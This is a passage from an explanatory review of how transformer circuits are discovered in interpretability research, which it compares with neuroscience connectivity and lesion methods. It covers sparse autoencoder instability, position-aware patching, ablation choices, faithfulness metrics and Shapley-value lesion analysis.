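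A node with two functions can produce a false path. Suppose a head receives a name from component P and passes it to the output, and separately sends component Q the position where the sentence began. Both functions matter to the behaviour, so patching correctly finds an edge from P to the head and another from the head to Q. The circuit then appears to contain a path from P to Q, although no information travels from P to Q through the head. If a head's two functions push the answer in opposite directions by equal amounts, patching the whole head shows no effect, just as the node covering A and D had no correlation with B.

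InterpBench is poorly suited to revealing these errors because its training method assigns each job to a whole head or MLP block. An algorithm that searches over heads and MLP blocks therefore starts with the right nodes. To create an equivalent of NetSim's mixed regions, a benchmark would need to train two unrelated jobs into the same head.

### Sparse features that change between training runs

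If heads and neurons are too coarse, researchers can use learned features as nodes, as in attribution graphs. They train sparse autoencoders to learn such features by reconstructing a model's activations, hoping that each feature will have a single meaning.

Training a sparse autoencoder a second time can produce a different set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random initialisation. With 131,000 features for one MLP block of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. They found similar instability in three language models and several types of autoencoder. They conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, but should not be taken as a complete list of what the model uses.

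Two researchers could draw circuits for the same language model computation with mostly different nodes. Neuroscientists have the same problem, and Smith, Vidaurre and colleagues call comparisons between brain networks "inherently flawed" if the nodes do not correspond.

How much this matters depends on which features are unstable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But they aren't just noise, because different runs can describe the same information with different features. If a model stores some information in a plane, for example, one run might describe the plane with "north" and "east" features, and another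 with "north-east" and "north-west". An analyst could avoid this mismatch by treating the whole plane as one node.

The most important features can be unstable when a model's activations vary far more in one direction than in any other. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined five such models. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur in other runs. Across the five models, only 5 to 11 per cent of the top 50 recurred, compared with 47 to 63 per cent of all features. Removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoders raised the rate for the top 50 to between 73 and 99.5 per cent. These results are compatible with the finding that important features are stable if that direction caused most of the instability, but anyone who skips this correction may build a circuit from the least reliable features.

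Feature stability also depends on the training settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, after a billion training tokens, about 64 per cent of features were stable at a sparsity setting of 64, 56 per cent at 128 and almost none at 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted which features would be stable, with an AUROC of 0.869. A researcher could use them to flag doubtful nodes without training a second autoencoder.

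Other researchers are trying to make the features more stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) changes how the autoencoder is trained, and in Gemma 2 2B this made the features from separate runs more alike. The paper also attributes the apparent stability of another design, the archetypal autoencoder, to starting the runs with shared initial values. But a stable feature can still be the wrong node, just as a structural brain atlas can give the same borders every time and still cut across functional areas.

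### Scores pooled over token positions

A head runs at every token position in a prompt, and its job may differ from one position to the next. In the indirect object identification circuit, for example, name-mover heads do their work at the final position. Most automated methods nevertheless add up an edge's scores over all positions and then include or exclude the edge everywhere. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two errors that result. Three invented edges in a 12-token prompt show both:

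| Edge | Scores | Sum over positions | Largest absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 at one position, −5 at another | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | +5 at one position | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | +0.5 at all 12 positions | 6 | 0.5 |

Edge 1 has large effects at two positions, but they cancel, so the algorithm will miss it. This lowers recall. Edge 3 ranks highest although it has very little effect at any position, and including it lowers precision.

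Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges for indirect object identification in several ways to find out how common these errors are. Preventing cancellation between positions changed 17.1 per cent of the edges in the top 1 per cent. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position, instead of the total of their absolute scores, changed 17.5 per cent. Each of these changes replaced about 55 of the top 320 edges. Changing only the sample of prompts changed less than 4 per cent. These figures compare rankings with each other, not with a known circuit, so they show that pooling affects which edges rank highest but don't measure how much it reduces precision or recall.

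Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives each edge a separate score at each position. It also scores the links that attention creates between positions. To score these links, PEAP replaces a head's query, key or value at one position with the corrupted version and recalculates the head's output. It then multiplies the change in that output by the gradient of the metric, as EAP does.

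PEAP's circuits matched the faithfulness of position-blind ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges on the task of completing a war's end date. Part of this difference comes from how edges are counted, since a position-blind circuit must include an edge at every position even if it matters at only one. The smaller circuit is still more informative, because it shows where in the prompt each step happens.

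Positions are harder to compare when prompts vary in length. Haklay and colleagues divided each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both counted as the subject. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose the spans and apply them to the prompts.

Using spans again raises the problem of where to draw borders. For the war task, Claude at first put all four digits of the starting year in one span. People had split the year into its first two and last two digits, which makes sense because the model has to produce a number larger than the last two. After learning which tokens most affected the model's output, Claude made the same split, and small circuits became more faithful. As with brain regions, borders worked better when they were based on how the system behaves than on appearance. But there is no agreed correct set of spans, and the method requires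 every prompt to have the same spans in the same order.

Circuits that do not distinguish between token positions are still common. For instance, Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test whether their 75 circuits differ at individual positions or in features inside a component.

### Training a transformer to have cleaner nodes

Unlike neuroscientists, who have to accept the brain as it is, interpretability researchers can train a different network. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, a model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

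The nodes in these models are much smaller than heads. They include individual neurons, channels inside a head, and points where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Every non-zero weight is an edge. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues learned a mask to find the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every other node at its average activation. At the same task performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well overall.

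One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

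Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole context. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the circuit than faithfulness alone, because the circuit predicted an error on inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

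For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same capability. Making a model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

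Sparsity also reduces superposition without eliminating it. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Even the quotation-mark circuit used nine of the 41 edges between its four main components and the rest of the network. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

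A clean circuit in a sparse model may not exist in the dense models that people use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

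## Confounds that disappear in a transformer and confounds that return

Even when the nodes are well chosen, the inferred connections can be wrong because a confound, meaning something other than the connection under study, can change the measured effect. In fMRI, the main confounds are blood responses with different delays, inputs that several regions share, unequal noise, and equations that don't match the brain. Transformers have almost none of these, but the prompts and ablations used to study them introduce new ones.

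### Delays, shared inputs and the wrong equations

As in NetSim, a region with a slow blood response can appear to follow a region it drives, which misleads methods that rely on timing. These delays also differ between people and change over time, according to the review of causal methods by Bielczyk and colleagues. Newer scanning protocols can take up to ten measurements a second, but the signal becomes much noisier and the blood responds no faster. *Causal Discovery for fMRI data* (Rawls, Andrews and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers usually avoid the problem by ignoring the order of the measurements.

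The effect of a shared input is hard to remove even when the scanner records that input. When Z drives both X and Y, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with Z, X and Y can have a correlation of 0.64 without any direct link. Partial correlation reduces this to zero if the recording of Z is perfect, but only to 0.47 if half the variance in the recording is noise.

Some shared inputs have no node of their own. Rawls and colleagues give the examples of the raphe nucleus and the locus coeruleus, small regions that supply the brain with serotonin and noradrenaline. Brain maps typically merge both with neighbouring regions. In the resting-brain study that Rawls and colleagues review, the researchers reported patterns across many connections and avoided claims about single ones. They did not try to model hidden causes.

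Every method also fits a set of equations that the brain may not follow. For example, scanners and standard processing blur together the signals of neighbouring areas, and Rawls and colleagues warn that current methods will report the resulting correlations as causal influence. Methods such as LiNGAM need non-Gaussian signals, which the resting-brain study found in the cortex of every subject but not in the regions beneath it. Methods that assume Gaussian signals still find connections well, but in some simulations the directions they give are essentially random.

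### When one region is noisier than another

Bielczyk, Llera and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing robustness of pairwise methods for effective connectivity in magnetic resonance imaging*, tested what happens when two connected regions differ in noise or signal strength. They used a DCM to simulate ten minutes of one region driving another, then measured how often each method identified the driver, which guessing would do half the time.

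In the first experiment, the signal strength stayed at 1 while the variance of the neural noise ranged from 0.2 to 5, set separately for each region. The noise was strongest at low frequencies, as it is in real brains. The second experiment had no noise, but the strength of each region's own input ranged from 0.2 to 5. The researchers ran 500 simulations for every combination.

| Method | Unequal noise | Unequal signal strength |
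|---|---|---|
| Granger causality | Around chance throughout | Around chance throughout |
| Patel's tau | Falls towards chance as the driver gets noisier | Chance when one signal is more than about three times the other |
| Pairwise likelihood ratios | Falls to chance as either region gets noisier | Chance when one signal is more than about three times the other |

Patel's tau still worked when the driven region was noisy, as long as the driver's signal was stronger than its noise. Only the researchers' own classifier performed above chance at every signal strength.

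The arithmetic of pairwise likelihood ratios helps explain these failures. In the earlier example, where X drove Y with a coefficient of 0.5, the averages of X²Y and XY² were 0.5 and 0.25. If we add Gaussian neural noise to X with four times the variance of its signal, rescale both regions to a variance of 1, and keep the coefficient at 0.5, the averages fall to about 0.045 and 0.022. The larger one still points to X, but the two are so close that random error in a scan of normal length can easily reverse their order.

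Scanner noise can be worse, because it affects the recording of X without passing on to Y. If this noise has three times the variance of X's signal, the two averages are equal. With any more noise, the method wrongly identifies Y as the driver, and a longer scan would make that error more certain.

Unequal signals also nearly remove the difference between the two averages, which the method relies on. When Y's own input is much stronger than X's influence, both averages are close to zero. When X's influence is much stronger, Y is nearly a copy of X, and the averages are nearly equal.

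### What full access to a transformer removes

A researcher can read every activation in a transformer exactly, so measurement noise does not vary between heads and no blood response delays the signal. The computation graph fixes the direction of every edge. The model's equations are also known, so the equations used in an analysis differ from them only if the researcher approximates them.

All the heads in a transformer layer read the same residual stream, so shared inputs are everywhere. Two heads in layer 5 that draw on the same MLP block may have strongly correlated activations, although neither affects the other. Correlating their activations would produce the same false link as in fMRI. Patching avoids this error because replacing one head's output leaves the other unchanged.

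However, patching requires a replacement value. The result depends on that value as well as on the component, which is how new confounds arise.

### How the corrupted prompts shape the circuit

In the earlier example of indirect object identification, the corrupted prompt changes only the second "Mary" to "John". Both prompts begin "When John and Mary went to the store", so the activations over those words are identical. Patching the edges that carry the two names out of this opening therefore has no effect, so a discovery algorithm will omit those edges even though the model needs them to answer. The resulting circuit explains how the model works out which name appears twice.

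Kevin Wang and colleagues instead used corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. The names in the opening then differ between the original and corrupted prompts, so the edges that carry them matter too. Neither kind of corrupted prompt reveals the components that detect that a name should come next, because that is true of every prompt.

Even token frequency, which is unrelated to the task, can change the circuit ACDC finds. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew the tokens for their copying task from four bands, ranging from rare to common in the training data. The circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. But edges that ACDC found for only one band also improved performance on the others, so the larger circuits may not mean that the model copies rare tokens in a different way.

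### Six choices in an ablation experiment

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had already compared a few ways of patching when Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how a larger set of choices affects faithfulness. They identified six ways in which experiments vary:

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | Heads and MLP blocks, neurons, learned features |
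| Type of component | Nodes, edges, whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, another prompt's activation, noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only specified ones |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They then retested published circuits with different choices.

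For indirect object identification, faithfulness was the circuit's lead for the correct name as a percentage of the full model's lead. Wang and colleagues reported 87 per cent. They described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but tested it by replacing whole heads with averages. Miller and colleagues instead replaced the edges outside the circuit, which tests the published description more exactly, and median faithfulness rose to well over 100 per cent. Scores fell when they used activations from other prompts instead of averages, although the drop was statistically significant only for whole heads. Scores also fell when they replaced activations at every token position.

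Testing whole heads gives a different result because it keeps every connection between the circuit's heads, including those that are not part of the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly found that keeping all the outgoing edges of the selected nodes raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The docstring circuit completes Python documentation in a small four-layer model with no MLP blocks. The researchers who discovered it tested it by replacing whole heads' activations with those from another prompt. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges with activations from another prompt, the circuit chose the correct answer much less often. It did much better when they used average activations instead. Limiting the circuit to its published token positions also lowered the scores substantially, which suggests that it depends on computation at positions the published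 description leaves out.

Even the method of averaging affected the scores. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. But if each prompt is scored separately, the circuit gets 75 and 300 per cent, which average 187.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the separate scores gave substantially higher results for the indirect object circuit. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the full model hardly preferred either name and the calculation divided by a number close to zero.

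Miller and colleagues also showed that the choice of ablation can determine which edges count as correct in a compiled model. In the Tracr program that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens, the edge carrying position information is necessary if ablation replaces activations with zeros, but not if it replaces them with activations from another prompt. ACDC's developers had counted this edge as part of the true circuit but searched for it using activations from other prompts. Miller and colleagues removed such edges from the ground truth and changed two other algorithms to score edges instead of nodes. All three algorithms then recovered the circuits of two Tracr models perfectly, which showed that their earlier errors had come from the test.

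### Circuits that outperform the full model

A score above 100 per cent can mean that the circuit leaves out something the model does. Suppose name-mover heads add 6 to the lead of "John" over "Mary", and negative name movers subtract 2, so the full model's lead is 4. Leaving the negative heads out of the circuit means replacing their outputs with an average over prompts with many other names. This average favours neither name, so the lead rises to 6 and the circuit scores 150 per cent.

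*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) also attributes scores above 1 to components that work against the answer. The published indirect object circuit includes the negative heads, so its high score under edge ablation needs another explanation. The circuit may lack some of the edges that make those heads work.

A circuit's faithfulness score can far exceed 1, the score that would match the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit that scores 3.48. A circuit that scores 1.5 is as far from the model's behaviour as one that scores 0.5. Measures based on KL divergence penalise departures in either direction, so they do not reward a circuit for overshooting.

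Gao and colleagues still used averages for their sparse models, partly because averages produce more complete circuits than activation patching does. They acknowledge the objections that averages can push a model into unnatural states and remove variation it relies on. A stricter test, which replaced activations with individual samples, was also much harder for their circuits to pass.

### Activations that the model never produces

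Replacement values can combine into a state that no prompt would produce, even if each value is normal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a simple case. Suppose a model's activations always lie within a circle of radius 1. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre.

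A patch that introduces an unusual activation is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But the activation may set off a pathway the model never normally uses, and the patch can then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Zero is a particularly arbitrary replacement because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for a component.

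In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways of this kind in four pretrained language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed later layers outside their normal range. Switching a pathway off showed whether an intervention had depended on it.

Distributed alignment search trains an intervention to find the direction in a model's activations that carries a chosen piece of information. In tests on a task where the model had to choose between "he" and "she", most of the planted pathways made individual neurons behave abnormally. Between 81 and 100 per cent of the search's successful interventions got more than half their effect from the planted pathways. Two common measures of the distance between the patched activation and normal activations were worse than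 chance at identifying the successes that depended on a planted pathway.

The problem was much rarer in unmodified models. At most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia relied on neurons active outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, a restricted version of the search relied on such activity in about 30 per cent of its successes on a subject–verb agreement task. The true rates could be higher, because Liu and Chen's detector was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its normal range but their combination was unusual. These results cast more doubt on interventions chosen by an optimiser than on ordinary patching in small models.

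### Reconstruction error as a hidden cause

Attribution graphs reintroduce something like an unrecorded brain region, because their error terms contain whatever the transcoder missed. Grant and colleagues found a related problem in sparse autoencoders, whose reconstructions of a layer's activations had a measurably different distribution from the originals.

Suppose feature A raises the correct answer's lead by 3. Of this, 2 passes through other features and 1 passes through a computation that the transcoder failed to capture. The attribution graph attributes 2 to A and 1 to an error node. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show that this part of the effect also began with A.

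An unrecorded brain region can also make two other regions look connected when they are not. Reconstruction error does not create false links in this way, because the graph's edges are calculated from weights and activations, not correlations. The researcher can see how large each error is and test its consequences. Suppressing A in the original model would lower the lead by 3, showing that part of A's influence was missing from the graph.

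### Ablations that change the ranking

The choice of ablation matters most if it changes which circuit or algorithm looks best. Seth and colleagues credit Miller and colleagues with showing that it can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, but the 2024 paper tested how scores for given circuits change and reported no such reversal. Seth and colleagues' own results for indirect object identification do contain one:

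| Algorithm | Corrupted activations outside the circuit | Zeros outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 |

EAP-GP falls from joint first to fifth, while CD-T rises from fourth to first. These rankings come from one model, one task and one random seed, so they show that a reversal can happen but not how often it does.

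Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, studied the question on a larger scale. They made many same-sized variants of known circuits by swapping some components for others. For each pair of circuits, they checked whether the more faithful one also better reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. On the task of completing a war's end date, the more faithful circuit was the worse one in 4.4 per cent of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and in 53.4 per cent when they were zeros.

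Replacing activations with zeros sometimes caused fewer errors than replacing them with averages. When Geng and colleagues compared variants with the published indirect object circuit, averages led to the wrong choice in 33.9 per cent of pairs and zeros in 3.9 per cent. Errors were also common among circuits that four discovery algorithms had produced for language models. Even with replacement activations from other prompts, choosing by faithfulness gave the worse circuit in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the algorithm.

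These error rates need some caution. Geng and colleagues tested behaviour on the new prompts by replacing activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, which puts methods that use zeros or averages at a disadvantage. Many of the errors were also small. When the original comparison used the same kind of replacement, the median loss among misranked variants of the published language model circuits was one percentage point.

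To find out whether the replacements caused the errors, they took 100 misranked pairs and searched for a set of the model's original signals outside the circuits that would correct the ranking when restored. They found one for 96 pairs, and it worked on both the prompts used in the search and new ones. Some of these corrections may be due to luck, because the search could try up to 50 sets for each pair. But in 60 pairs, restoring only about 5 per cent of the groups of outside connections was enough, so a few inputs can determine which circuit looks better.

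Some rankings depend less on what replaces an ablated head's output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two ways of finding heads that take over when others fail. Ablating one head at a time gave an AUC of 0.60 when zeros replaced the head's output and 0.75 when averages did. Measuring each head's effect after other heads had already been ablated gave an AUC between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four types of replacement.

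### Does each ablation answer a different question?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is undefined until the researcher has chosen an ablation. If the circuit should include the components that detect that a name comes next, they recommend replacing activations with zeros. If it should explain only how the model selects the name, they recommend replacing them with averages, which preserve what the prompts have in common. On this view, two ablations that give different circuits may both be right.

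This is convincing for the position edge in the Tracr model. The program needs position information, but that information doesn't explain why two prompts of the same length get different answers. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether the researcher wants to explain what the program needs or why the answers differ.

It is less convincing for some of the other differences. The indirect object circuit's score rose as Miller and colleagues averaged activations over more prompts. This is measurement error, because nobody wants to know how a circuit performs with a poorly estimated average. Similarly, testing whole heads is a mistake if the claim is about particular edges, as they say themselves.

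Li and Janson (2024) identify a more general problem in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Replacing an activation deletes information, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. In a study of a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, Miller and colleagues replaced the whole model's activations with averages, and its accuracy was about 33 per cent, the same as guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, its accuracy was zero, because the replacements pointed to the wrong sport.

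To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component with whichever constant does the least damage to the model's performance. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about the current one. If another prompt-independent replacement does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing. For the median component on indirect object identification, the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zeros, 33 per cent as much as averages and 18 per cent as much as the activation from a randomly chosen prompt.

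Most of the damage from these ablations therefore did not come from losing the component's information. Replacing a component's output with zeros gives a wrong measure of how much the model depends on that information, even if it would suit some other question. Closely matched corrupted prompts did much better, since the best constant did 89 per cent as much damage as they did. That supports the usual practice in circuit discovery, at least for single components. But when Li and Janson ablated everything outside a circuit, matched prompts too did much more damage than the best constants.

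The best constant is not neutral either, because it is fitted to one task and can preserve anything that the task's prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a name. Researchers still have to decide what the circuit should explain, but they can check how much their result depends on the replacement. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this by measuring how the effect of a fixed set of heads changes with different replacements.

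## What removing one part at a time misses

An ablation can mislead even when the replacement value itself does no harm. Most experiments remove one component, measure the damage, and restore it before removing the next. Neuroscientists have long studied brain lesions in much the same way. One influential check on this approach used a computer chip, because engineers know what every part of a chip does.

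### A chip studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The simulation gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it could run real video games.

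Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each game. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" just because removing it stops only that game. Transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, such as adding binary digits. Suppose a transistor helps to carry a 1 during addition, and Donkey Kong is the only tested game that needs that carry while starting up. Removing the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong in the tests, but it would also stop any untested game that needed the same carry, so the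 label depends on which games the researchers tested.

Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if researchers could make the chip repeat a single operation. With closely matched clean and corrupted prompts, circuit researchers can come closer to this than neuroscientists can.

Even so, a circuit's name can be too broad. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models predict whether a sentence should continue with a person or an inanimate cause. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". The circuits they found had a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They then tested both the circuits and the full models on sentences from another dataset, with names as the possible answers. The full models were right 84 to 94 per cent of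 the time, but the circuits were right only 5 to 52 per cent of the time. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they had found a circuit for the original task, not a general circuit for animacy.

The other neuroscience methods also produced plausible but unhelpful results on the chip. For example, some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although their function had no direct connection with brightness.

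Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching activity within five regions of the chip and applied Granger causality. The analysis correctly detected that the decoder, which interprets instructions, influences the status bits, and that the registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But during Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and during Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. These signals involved no blood response, so the delays that cause trouble in fMRI cannot explain the errors.

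Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain than on a chip. They acknowledge that neurons are slower than transistors, work in parallel on a far greater scale, and typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs. But they argue that many of the other differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has only one type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and researchers can record or remove any part of it.

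This answer is convincing for Granger causality but less so for lesions, because the chip tolerates damage poorly. For 44 per cent of its transistors, removing just that one stops all three games. In a system with more redundancy, removing one part at a time can instead make essential parts look useless.

### Two parts that can do the same job

Suppose that two components contribute *a* and *b* to an output that cannot exceed 1:

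output = min(1, *a* + *b*), with *a* = *b* = 1

Removing either of the two components leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. An analyst who removes only one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though the output requires at least one of them.

If the output is instead *a* × *b*, removing either component reduces it from 1 to 0. The analyst will now give each component credit for the whole output. The table compares the two cases:

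| Measure | Either is enough: min(1, *a* + *b*) | Both are needed: *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost by removing *a* alone | 0 | 1 |
| Output gained by restoring *a* alone, after removing both | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of *a* | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction between *a* and *b* | −1 | +1 |

The first two rows correspond to noising and denoising, the two directions of activation patching. Noising misses components that can replace each other, and denoising misses those that only work together.

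Redundancy also affects the discovery algorithms. ACDC would remove whichever component it tested first, because the output would not change, and then have to keep the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that such redundancy is one reason greedy pruning produces different circuits for the same computation. EAP would score both components at zero, because the gradient of the output is zero at *a* + *b* = 2.

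EAP-IG would do better on this example. As *a* and *b* fall together from 1 to 0, the gradient is 0 until their sum reaches 1, and 1 after that. Its average is ½, so each component scores −½. These scores divide the total loss correctly, but they don't show that either component could replace the other.

The interaction in the last row does show this. Tan and colleagues define it for two edges as

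*I* = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes in the metric from patching each edge alone, and δ₁₂ is the change from patching both. For min(1, *a* + *b*) this gives −1 − 0 − 0 = −1, because removing both components does more damage than the two separate removals combined. For *a* × *b* it gives −1 + 1 + 1 = +1.

When both edges feed the same input of a component, Tan and colleagues show that the interaction is approximately

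*I* ≈ Δ*m*₁ᵀ *Q* Δ*m*₂

Here Δ*m*₁ and Δ*m*₂ are the changes in what the two edges carry. *Q* is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the shared input, calculated on the clean prompt. It measures how much the metric curves.

For example, suppose the metric is *u*², where *u* is the sum of two edges that each carry 1. Patching either edge to 0 lowers the metric by 3, from 4 to 1. Patching both lowers it by 4, from 4 to 0, so the interaction is −4 + 3 + 3 = 2. The second derivative of *u*² is 2, so the formula also gives (−1) × 2 × (−1) = 2. If the metric were linear in *u*, *Q* would be zero and the two effects would add up.

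The approximation requires small changes and a smooth metric. It fails for min(1, *a* + *b*), where *Q* is zero on the clean prompt but the true interaction is −1. The exact definition still works there, but it requires patching each pair, and GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges form about 512 million pairs.

Removing every pair of components in turn can still miss some that matter. If three components can each supply the whole output, the output changes only when all three are removed.

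### Removing parts in combination

Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* that analyzing even simple neuronal systems requires lesioning parts in combination. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA) in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. MSA is based on a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members.

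To calculate a Shapley value, imagine removing every component and then restoring them one at a time in a random order. Each component gets credit for the change in performance when it returns. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

*S* is the set of components already restored when component *i* returns, and *v*(*S*) is the network's performance with only those components working. For min(1, *a* + *b*), the first component to return raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each component is first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

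For *a* × *b*, the second component restored gets all the credit, so each component again averages ½ over the two orders. A Shapley value therefore measures how much a component contributes, but does not show whether another component can replace it or must be present for it to have an effect.

Keinan and colleagues tested MSA on a model of the neural circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish, and on data from experiments that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) applied the method to the worm *C. elegans*, using data from earlier experiments in which researchers destroyed sensory neurons with lasers. The eight pairs of neurons could be removed in 256 combinations, but the data covered only 31, so a statistical model predicted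 the rest.

MSA and the original experimenters identified the same neuron pair as most important for moving towards attractive chemicals. MSA gave another pair, ASH, a negative value, meaning that on average the worms did better without it. This fits other evidence that ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals.

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared single and combined lesions in a network of 19 artificial neurons that played Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Removing neuron 0 hardly affected its score, but cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection.

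Neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. Input from neuron −4 excites it, while its connection to itself keeps it quiet. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut only that self-connection, neuron 0 became overactive and the player froze. Removing the whole neuron was harmless because it could no longer freeze the player. Cutting both the self-connection and the input from neuron −4 also restored the score. When a second lesion undoes the damage from the first, neuroscientists call it a paradoxical lesion effect. They first described it in cats.

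A simplified version, with 1 for normal play and 0 for a frozen player, shows how Shapley values handle this:

| Self-connection | Input from neuron −4 | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 |
| Present | Removed | 1 |
| Removed | Present | 0 |
| Removed | Removed | 1 |

The self-connection adds nothing if it returns first and 1 if it returns second, so its value is ½. The input subtracts 1 if it returns first and nothing if it returns second, so its value is −½. Removing the input alone would have suggested that it had no effect.

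Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same signs in the real network. MSA ranked neuron 0 as the most important, whereas single lesions had identified two input neurons as most important. The lesions that lowered the score most also tended to cause the largest changes in functional connectivity, another common measure, which would have made the single-lesion ranking look more trustworthy. The Shapley values showed no such relationship with functional connectivity.

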